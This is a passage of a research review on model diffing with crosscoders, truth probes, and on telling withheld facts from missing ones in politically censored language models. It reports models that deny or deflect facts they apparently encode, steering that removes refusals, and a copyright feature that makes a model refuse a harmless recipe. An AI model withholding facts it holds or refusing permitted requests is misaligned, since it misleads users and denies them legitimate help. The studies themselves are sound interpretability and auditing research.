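Later results also show that the direction that best detects truth is not always the one that most affects a model's answers. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, the direction that best detected truthful answers changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between averages did. Ying and colleagues found that pushing along specialised truth directions made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the most general one made it slightly worse. The general direction is the easiest to compare across subjects, but it may play little part in producing the answers.

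These four conditions apply to a way of representing truth, so meeting them doesn't show whether a model believes a particular statement. For that, the probe's classification of "Popov invented the radio" would also have to be coherent with its classification of related statements, such as "Marconi invented the radio", and the model would have to use it. If the classification is coherent but there is no sign that the model uses it, we can say that the model encodes the claim as true, and compare it with another model on that basis.

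## Finding political differences inside two models

Truth probes and fact edits find only the disagreements that somebody thought to test. Model diffing instead compares two models' representations of ordinary text and lists internal differences for a person to inspect, as a programmer's diff tool lists the lines that changed between two versions of a file.

### One dictionary for two models

The method relies on sparse features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's representations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few for any one token. For a sentence about an election in Hong Kong, the active features might include one for elections, one for Chinese place names and several for grammar. Researchers name each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so the name is an interpretation.

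Two dictionaries trained separately would not correspond, for the same reason that the columns of two models don't. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training one dictionary on both models. Their crosscoder reads both models' representations of the same text and computes a single strength $f_i$ for each feature *i*. It then rebuilds each representation using that model's own direction for the feature. Leaving out constants,

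$$\hat x_A=\sum_i f_i\,d_i^A,\qquad \hat x_B=\sum_i f_i\,d_i^B .$$

A shared feature is therefore one that is active on the same text in both models, even if its two directions look nothing alike. Training minimises

$$\lVert x_A-\hat x_A\rVert^2+\lVert x_B-\hat x_B\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\right).$$

The first two terms measure the errors in rebuilding each model, and the third penalizes every active feature, with *λ* setting the size of the penalty. After training, researchers divide the length of a feature's direction in model A by the sum of its lengths in both models. A result near 0.5 means that both models share the feature, near 1 that only model A has it, and near 0 that only model B does.

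### Why shared features win

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) explains that this loss favours shared features. Suppose a feature removes 5 units of error from each model it describes and adds a penalty of 2 units for each. A feature in one model lowers the loss by 3 units, and a feature shared by both lowers it by 6. When the dictionary has too few places for every feature, training keeps the shared one.

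Features exclusive to one model then have to be active more often to be included in the dictionary. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned version, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text. An exclusive feature for a fact that seldom comes up removes little error, so it may never be included.

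Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, deal with the problem by reserving places. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into features for model A only, features for model B only, and a shared set *S*. In simplified form, the loss is

$$\Bigl\lVert x_A-\sum_{i\in A\cup S}f_i\,d_i^A\Bigr\rVert^2+\Bigl\lVert x_B-\sum_{i\in B\cup S}f_i\,d_i^B\Bigr\rVert^2 .$$

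Features reserved for Llama can't help reconstruct Qwen's activations, so training doesn't push them to become shared. The crosscoder also replaces the penalty on active features with a rule that keeps only the strongest ones, about 200 per token on average. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) had found that this rule produces more features that are really specific to one model.

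To check the design against known answers, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated artificial representations from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two imaginary models. The dedicated version found more of the 102 than the standard one, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It also usually marked more features as exclusive by mistake. The researchers accept these extra mistakes because, in a safety check, missing a real difference is worse than investigating a false one. The mistakes are harder to accept when the goal is to count the differences between two models.

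### Llama against Qwen

The first real comparison was between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of representations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. The models split text into tokens differently (one might treat "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9"), so the researchers matched stretches of text and took the last token of each. The dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% (6,553) reserved for each model.

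Nobody could read that many features. Claude 4.1 Opus, a language model, described each one from its ten strongest examples and flagged those that might involve harmful content, bias or censorship. It flagged 251 of Qwen's features and 351 of Llama's, and the researchers looked for promising ones among them. The political features with clear effects were:

- **In Qwen:** a broad feature for alignment with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives, and narrower ones for Taiwan's relations with China, Hong Kong's political status and Chinese loans to developing countries.
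- **In Llama:** a feature for American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is unique and superior to other nations.

The automatic descriptions mostly name subjects rather than opinions. For example, the description of the CCP feature mentions human rights issues, dissent and persecution in China, which the party's critics also write about. The researchers call the feature an alignment feature because of how steering it changes the model's output.

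### What steering changes

A steering strength of 1 matches the feature's strongest activation in the training text.

Qwen normally declines to answer when asked about the significance of 4 June 1989. When Jiralerspong and Bricken subtracted the CCP feature at a strength of 1.5, Qwen described the protests, the use of the army and reports of civilian casualties. When they added the feature at a strength of 2, Qwen defended the government's actions as a way to maintain stability. Llama normally suggests Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada when asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement. When they added the exceptionalism feature at a strength of 0.5, Llama ranked the United States first for its economy, army, innovation and culture. Subtracting the feature had no clear effect, so there is little sign that Llama's ordinary answers depend on it.

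The researchers then wrote 30 prompts for each of these two features, added the feature at a range of strengths, and had Claude rate the answers from 1 to 5. Adding each feature raised the ratings strongly in its own model while the text stayed coherent, but had almost no effect in the other model.

The scale for the CCP prompts combines refusal and propaganda. An open discussion scores 1, a refusal or smooth deflection scores 3, and obvious propaganda scores 5. A fall from 3 to 1 can therefore mean that the model has stopped refusing, and a rise from 3 to 5 can mean that it has started producing propaganda. An average over 30 prompts doesn't separate these changes.

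To check that Llama's feature didn't represent national pride in general, the researchers also steered it while asking the model to describe China, India and Italy. The answers turned into praise of the United States, which is good evidence that the feature concerns that country in particular. But these examples used strengths of 4, 10 and 5, far above anything in the training text, so they are weak evidence about the feature's role in normal use.

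### The exclusivity score

A crosscoder that reserves features for one model can't serve as the only evidence that the other model lacks them. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity with a separate stitching map between the models:

1. Use the map to carry a feature's direction from its own model into the other.
2. Steer both models at strengths from 0 to 10 while they answer three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?"
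3. Have Claude rate how similar the two effects are, from 1 to 5.
4. Subtract the rating from 6, so that a score of 5 means the effect didn't carry over at all.

All the political features listed above scored 5, as did features for hiking trails, severe winter weather, building materials and installing software on Ubuntu. In one of the paper's examples, a Llama feature for floating islands made Llama describe an island resort, while the version carried over to Qwen made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen can surely represent hiking trails and islands, so a score of 5 may mean only that one linear map did not map the feature to the matching direction.

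The map itself may be part of the problem. The formula in the paper's appendix adds the map's constant term to every direction carried across. That term is needed to map positions, but it should cancel out for a direction, which is the difference between two positions. If the researchers did add it, it would push every carried feature the same way and make real matches look worse. In three of the paper's five examples, the carried feature made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", which fits this suspicion, although heavily steered models often repeat themselves anyway.

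### A second pair and repeated runs

The second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found another CCP feature in the DeepSeek model, with similar effects. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because DeepSeek made that model by further training the base version of Qwen3-8B, so it and Qwen3-8B may have inherited the feature from the same place.

GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that made it identify itself as ChatGPT and another that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Adding the copyright feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

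Training also involves chance, so Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the Llama–Qwen comparison with different starting points and different numbers of reserved features:

| Feature | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment (Qwen) | found | found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | found | found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese lending (Qwen) | not found | found | 2 of 3 |
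| Hong Kong (Qwen) | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 (Qwen) | not found | not found | 1 of 3 |
| Native American history (Llama) | not found | not found | 1 of 3 |

The CCP feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, but the standard for counting features as the same is fairly loose. The CCP feature's description covers dissent in China in one run, authoritarian governments in general in another, and the communist governments of China and North Korea in a third. Narrower features appear less reliably, and even the narrowest cover a whole subject such as Taiwan. Finding no feature for a particular dispute in one run is therefore very weak evidence that the models agree about it.

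### A shared direction for flattery

The same crosscoder also found features that the two models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) that they had found in Llama without the crosscoder. They picked the ten shared features closest to it and averaged those features' directions in Qwen, giving closer features more weight. Steering Qwen with the result made it flatter the user much as Llama did. Directions for malicious behaviour and for making things up also carried over, and the direction for making things up led both models to invent Nobel Prize winners.

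The dictionary feature closest to the sycophancy direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with it, so the transfer worked by combining several shared features. The evidence is sample answers rather than ratings over many prompts, but the models' answers are strikingly similar.

Llama and Qwen therefore have enough in common for a complicated behaviour to carry over, but one has a direction for CCP narratives, and the researchers found no linear counterpart to it in the other. This is the clearest published case of two models that are broadly aligned but differ on a specific political topic. A few political features would barely lower an overall similarity score, but the paper doesn't report CKA or a neighbour score for these models, so we don't know how high their overall similarity is.

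The 90% of features in the shared set can't replace such a score, because the researchers chose that percentage before training. The crosscoder also leaves about 18% of the variation in the representations unexplained, and it can't detect any differences there.

### How much exclusivity is built in

Suppose we compared a model with an exact copy of itself, again reserving 5% of the dictionary for each. Training would still fill many of the reserved places, because each feature there reduces the error for its own copy. We would get thousands of "exclusive" features, and they would be much the same for both copies.

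Similarly, Qwen and Llama each have exclusive features for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules, yet both refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, but they also call these features potential false positives. They found no exclusive feature for CCP narratives in Llama and none for American exceptionalism in Qwen, which makes the political features more credible than most of the others.

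Of the 6,553 features reserved for Qwen, 5,129 were active and had a description that passed an automatic check. For Llama, the number was 4,133. Only a handful of these features corresponded to a clear difference in behaviour.

The filtering also limits what this method can find. Claude looked for features related to harm, bias or censorship, so it might not have flagged one for a disagreement about who invented the radio. The researchers also expected the political features, because earlier work had found that a DeepSeek model refuses to discuss subjects sensitive to the CCP. However, Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post announcing the research, presents the CCP feature as an example of the unknown problems that ordinary tests can miss. According to the paper, the copyright feature was the surprising one. A stricter test would hide the models' names from whoever reads the features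 and include some pairs of models with no known political difference.

### Replications and later methods

A brief search found no independent replication of the political features. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to make model comparisons depend less on a single pair of models. The method describes a new model in terms of features from a reusable panel of reference models, and separately reports whatever the panel doesn't cover. If a Qwen feature were missing from Llama but present in six other models, it would make more sense to call Llama the unusual one.

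*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) trains two small models on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories, then compares them with a crosscoder. One is an ordinary network, and the other is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Any features exclusive to one model must therefore come from the architecture or the training process. Political comparisons need a baseline like this to show how many exclusive features to expect when the training text is identical.

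An inactive feature doesn't prove that a model has no political content. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the base version of a model with the version trained to follow instructions. It identifies five features with recognisable political content, which were sometimes active in the base version. In the instruction-following version, all five were inactive on all 84 test prompts. The paper nevertheless argues that this training leaves the model's partisan structure intact. One of the five features was active on prompts about abortion and Planned Parenthood, but also on prompts about healthy breakfasts and buying a car, so a political label describes it only loosely.

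### Belief, framing or output rule

Jiralerspong and Bricken state that calling a feature exclusive to one model is a claim about representation. Llama may understand CCP narratives well without having a single direction for them that matches Qwen's. It could spread the same information over several features, or encode it in a way that a linear map misses. The researchers don't know where the features come from, and Anthropic notes that they could result from deliberate training or from the data.

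The copyright feature is the easiest to classify. It is an output rule, not evidence that the models have different beliefs. Subtracting it stops GPT-OSS-20B from refusing, but the model then invents the lyrics to "Love Story". The feature controls whether the model attempts an answer and has nothing to do with whether it has memorized the song.

Qwen's CCP feature restricts what the model outputs on the question about June 1989. Subtracting a direction is unlikely to add information about the protests, so the model probably contained it already. On Hong Kong, the effect looks more like framing. Qwen's normal answer gives the official position on "one country, two systems", while the answer with the feature subtracted adds the 2021 electoral changes and the prosecution of critics. Most of the facts in the two answers are compatible, but the answers would give a reader very different impressions.

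Adding the feature changes what the model asserts about Taiwan. Qwen's normal answer attributes the claim that Taiwan is part of China to the Chinese government and notes that Taiwan governs itself. The steered answer states the claim as a fact. This comes closest to a difference in belief, but it happens under steering, and one answer in one wording wouldn't count as holding a proposition even in the weakest sense.

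Llama's feature mostly affects framing. The steered answer contains real facts, such as the size of the American economy, arranged so that the United States always comes first.

A truth probe could help to settle whether the CCP feature changes what Qwen encodes as true or only what it answers. A researcher could add the feature and then subtract it, each time applying the probe in a layer after the steered one to statements such as "Soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989" and their denials. If Qwen's answers changed but the probe's results did not, the feature would affect only the answers. If the results changed too, the researcher would have to steer with an unrelated feature of the same size, because any large change to the activations might disturb the probe. The researcher could then probe Llama with the same statements. Matching results would mean that the two models encode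 the killings alike, even though only Qwen has the feature.

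## Telling withheld facts from missing ones

Suppose one model describes how soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and another denies that this happened. The second model may never have learned the fact (a missing fact), or it may have learned from its training text that nobody died (a contrary claim). Or its developer may have trained it not to state a fact that it encodes (a withheld fact). The two models agree in what they encode only in the last case.

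### What each case predicts

Some models write out a reasoning trace before they answer, which gives us one more thing to compare.

| Evidence | Missing fact | Contrary claim | Withheld fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity score | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged, but the models may diverge on sensitive prompts |
| Truth probe | Uncertain, or favours the more familiar claim | Classifies the contrary claim as true | Classifies the fact as true |
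| Repeated answers | Vary, or admit ignorance | Give the contrary claim in most wordings | Refuse, change the subject or deny the fact, but occasionally state it |
| Reasoning trace | Contains guesses | Supports the contrary claim | May contain the fact, or a reason to avoid it |
| Effect of encouraging honesty in general | Small | Small | More correct statements |

An overall score can't distinguish the three cases, because one fact hardly affects it. A comparison limited to sensitive prompts can be more useful. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained a base version of Qwen to reproduce the internal activations of the instruction-following version on harmless prompts. The match carried over to other subjects, but not to prompts that are sensitive in China. In a pair of Llama 2 models, activations matched better on those sensitive prompts than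 on the average harmless prompt. So Qwen's later training seems to have changed how it processes these subjects, though the divergence doesn't show whether the model still encodes the facts.

The probe has to test for truth, not for political sensitivity. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes to tell 24 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party from 24 similar prompts on other subjects. Every probe was 100% accurate on its training prompts, but so was a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels. On subjects left out of training, the real probes still scored 94% to 100% at their best layers. This shows that the models encode whether a subject is sensitive, which they could do without encoding any particular fact about it.

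### What DeepSeek's answers leave out

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces with its answers. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material censored in China, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each. They also tested 20 topics unlikely to trigger censorship, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

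Twelve of the sensitive topics produced no answer. DeepSeek's API rejected four of those prompts with an error message, so these four cases provide no evidence about what the model encodes. For 72 other topics, the trace contained at least one keyword from the prompt and the answer contained none. None of the 20 comparison topics produced either result. Qiu and colleagues report the 72 cases as 11.1% of valid responses, but that figure is the share of all 646 topics. Excluding the twelve topics with no answer, the share is 11.4%.

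The count measures overlap in words, not facts. An answer can repeat every keyword while denying what happened, or describe the event accurately in other words. The keywords also come from the prompt, so a trace that begins "The user is asking about the Wukan protests" would count as containing the topic even if the model had no information about Wukan. The 72 cases are good evidence that DeepSeek-R1 changes the subject, but weaker evidence that it withholds facts.

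In a second test, Qiu and colleagues gave each trace to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated its output as the answer that R1 should have given. R1's answers often lacked words that appeared in V3's output. On topics about specific events, "transparency" was missing from 52 answers and "fact" or "evidence" from 58. However, the most commonly missing words included "review", "dimension", "objective" and "suggestion". V3 received the trace without further instructions, so it may sometimes have reviewed the trace like an essay. These words would then appear in V3's output even if R1 had censored nothing.

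About a quarter of the prompts on historical topics led to refusals or irrelevant answers, yet R1's answers stayed close to what V3 produced from the traces. Qiu and colleagues suggest a different explanation for these results, which is that the reasoning had already moved away from the question because of filtering in the base model, bias in the training data or both. If bias in the training data was the cause, some of these facts may be missing rather than withheld.

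### Facts that censored models sometimes state

Better evidence of withholding comes from models that sometimes state a fact they usually deny. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, built a test from such cases:

1. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects that Chinese models often censor, such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs.
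2. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and the researchers kept the 100 with the least accurate answers. They used ten to develop their methods and 90 for the test.
3. GPT-4.1-mini answered each test question 20 times. Facts that appeared in at least three of its answers and passed a check by another model went on the list, which came to over 1,500.
4. The censored models answered each question ten times. A fact counted as recovered if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it.

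Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking recovered 26% of the facts in its ordinary state and 73% after training that encouraged honesty in general. The training examples contained nothing about the sensitive subjects, so the model must already have encoded most of the additional facts. The facts were also quite specific, such as the "Goddess of Democracy" being a symbol of the 1989 protests, so guessing wouldn't produce many of them.

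Casademunt and colleagues also tried prompt-only methods on three much larger models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Without these methods, all three scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. The prompts raised these scores considerably and reduced refusals. They also reduced false statements, but no method eliminated them. Turning reasoning on or off made little difference to the two Qwen3 models' honesty, so a reasoning trace isn't necessarily more honest than the answer.

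The Qwen models could also often identify their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, Qwen judged its truth almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Probes gave some support too, but each of their training pairs used the same true sentence twice, once after an instruction to give accurate information and once after an instruction to give false information. They may therefore detect a deceptive context rather than the truth of a statement.

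The researchers preferred questions that Qwen sometimes answered truthfully over those it always refused. This favours facts the model knows, so the 73% doesn't measure how much a typical censored model knows. The remaining 27% of facts could be missing from the model, still withheld, or left out of ten answers of limited length.

Some of the increase might not involve censorship either. As we saw earlier, models often fail to recall rare facts that they have stored, with no political reason to hide them. A stricter test would apply the same honesty training to neutral facts that are equally common in the training data. If recovery on those rose from 60% to 75%, we could estimate the part specific to sensitive facts as

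$$(73-26)-(75-60)=32\ \text{percentage points}.$$

The neutral figures are invented, and the subtraction assumes that general recall would improve equally for both kinds of fact.

Refusals can depend on a request's subject rather than on a model's ability. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that were identical except for their setting. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China than when it was a foreign or fictional place. Their refusals depended more on whether a request could help people organise than on whether it criticised the government, and they often refused to help with even peaceful pro-government rallies. A model that can plan a rally in an invented country can presumably plan one in China, so these refusals look like the result of an output rule. However,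 the requests were for help, so they don't test whether a model holds a particular fact.

Counting refusals can miss withholding entirely. In one family of models that Frank tested, refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations while the slant towards the party's account rose to the top of the scale. The exact rise in slant is less certain than the fall in refusals, because an AI model scored the slant, and on a related task human and AI judges agreed on detailed categories only 54% to 57% of the time.

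### What state media adds to training data

A model trained on one-sided text can give one-sided answers without being instructed to censor anything. Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for this in six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026). They first collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, then searched for similar wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset. They found it in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites wouldn't remove most of this material.

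Commercial models have probably seen such text too. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic correctly completed distinctive phrases from state-coordinated articles 3% to 10% of the time when given the first half. This was at least as often as they completed common phrases from CulturaX.

To test whether the text changes answers, the researchers continued training Llama 2 13B, whose training data had contained little Chinese, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled articles on similar events had a weaker effect, as did a random sample of web documents. The original model described China as an autocracy, as did a copy trained on 64,000 random web documents, but a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles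 described it as a democratic country.

This is the best evidence here that training data can change what a model asserts without any training to refuse. But most of the measurements are of how favourable an answer is, and one answer can be more favourable than another without contradicting it. Waight and colleagues also acknowledge they don't know how closely their procedure resembles the training of commercial models. A truth probe could help show whether the retrained Llama still encodes its earlier claim.

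A model may give different accounts in different languages. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and English, human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions on other subjects, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, answers in a country's language were more favourable to those in power when its media were less free. This is a correlation found in old models, but Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

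The question also arises outside China. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages in the FineWeb training datasets. State media made up 17.8% of all the Uyghur web text. If independent accounts of an event are rare in a language, a model may learn a state's version mainly because its training data contains little else.

### Comparing models from several countries

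Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time. Refusal rates for the five American models ranged from 0% to 2.8%.

Wrong answers were more evenly spread between the two groups. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' responses missed the key facts entirely, compared with 6% to 10% for the others. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. We can't tell from that answer whether the model was withholding the truth or had never learned it.

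Pan and Xu tried to separate the two explanations by also asking in English. If gaps in Chinese-language text caused the refusals, they should mostly disappear in English. Refusals became less common, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics. Both results favour deliberate restrictions as the explanation, but a developer who filtered sensitive material in every language could also produce them. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

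To judge models from all countries by the same standard, we need questions that don't treat one country's model as neutral. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2024) comes closer to this. The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positively its own description portrayed the person.

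Chinese models answering in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models answering in English did. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Western models were also slanted, describing people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights relatively positively. Models from Arabic-speaking countries differed most from the rest, and answers in Russian were relatively critical of the West.

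Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive values, and xAI's Grok to those who put national sovereignty first. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan to those associated with central planning.

The differences Buyl and colleagues found between models' descriptions of people are mostly in evaluation rather than facts. For example, two models can agree on everything Edward Snowden did and still portray him differently. The researchers checked that each description broadly matched the person's Wikipedia summary, which should have removed most cases where a model didn't know about the person. The study doesn't identify whether training data, later training or something else caused the differences,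 and its 2024 models are now old.

Developers outside China also intervene in political output. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged a change that had steered Grok towards a specific political topic. Western models' answers should therefore not be treated as the uncensored truth by default, even if they are more accurate about the events of 1989. The list of facts in the Qwen test came from an American model, which is reasonable for well-documented events. A test of American models would need facts from elsewhere, and questions on subjects that their developers have reasons to avoid.

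### Is censorship a thin layer?

The recovered facts support the view that all capable models have the same picture of the world, and that censorship hides facts without removing them, only for some well-known events. Frank also removed the internal direction associated with political sensitivity from four models, and three of them then gave accurate answers. But one of the four was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which presumably had little Chinese censorship to remove, so the result depends on at most three relevant models.

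Removing the direction didn't reveal an accurate account in the fourth model, which then invented or confused events in 72% of its answers. Frank concludes that the model's factual knowledge was entangled with the censorship. The removal may also have damaged its recall, so we can't infer that it never learned the facts.

A model's accuracy can also vary between claims about the same subject. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compared how strongly a model with 8 billion parameters favoured true and false statements on sensitive subjects. The model favoured the true statement that China's government deployed troops against civilian protesters at Tiananmen Square by a margin of +17.96. But it favoured a false alternative by almost as much (−17.56) over the true statement that China censors discussion of the massacre. It would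 therefore be misleading to describe the model as simply accurate or inaccurate about Tiananmen.

Some differences appear to begin before a developer teaches a model to refuse. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors*, the China-sensitive prompts also ranked among the most unusual 5% of groups for a DeepSeek base model, which had no instruction training. Refusals added later can't explain that result, though an unusual internal response doesn't prove censorship. Pan and Xu also point out that decades of online censorship have left Chinese text with little information about some protests.

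The thin-layer view is therefore most plausible for events such as the 1989 killings, which thousands of sources describe in several languages, and much less plausible for a local strike described only in posts that censors deleted within hours. Even where models encode the same facts, their outputs can differ on what those facts show, as with the descriptions of political figures. The political features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found don't settle the question, because their origin is unknown.

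### Filtering data before training

Training a finished model to refuse leaves most of its knowledge in place, while filtering the training data can prevent it from learning a fact at all. If the filter removes every account of an event, the fact will usually be missing from the model, and encouraging honesty won't recover it. If the filter removes only one side's account, the model may learn a contrary claim and state it sincerely, in the sense that its answers agree with what a probe finds. A filter that leaves indirect evidence may fail, since models can sometimes infer omitted facts.

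Chinese companies appear both to filter training data and to restrict what their models output. China's 2023 rules require developers to ensure that training data are lawful, and to screen and retrain models to prevent illegal content. According to a regulator's report that Pan and Xu quote, BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" in 2025, while other companies improved their blocking of sensitive output.

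Developers also filter data to counter state influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filter Russian-language text by topic, including text on LGBT rights and material justifying Russia's aggression against a sovereign country. They argue that Russian law suppresses other views on these topics, so the remaining text doesn't reflect a free consensus. The argument is reasonable, but the filter still determines which claims the model encounters. If it removed nearly all Russian discussion of a topic, the model might be unable to describe the Russian government's position accurately, let alone rebut it. The problem is worse in a language with little text, such as Uyghur, where removing all state media would discard more than a sixth of the web data.

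An experiment could test how to tell withheld facts from missing ones by training four copies of a small model. The first would be trained on the full text, the second on the same text and then to refuse, the third on text without any account of chosen events, and the fourth on text with only a false account of them. All four should have high overall similarity scores, because most of their data are the same. On the chosen events, a truth probe should classify the facts as true in the first two copies, give uncertain results in the third and rate the false account as more likely in the fourth. General honesty training should then restore correct answers only in the second copy. If it also improved the third copy's answers, that copy's training text still contained enough evidence for the model to work out what happened.
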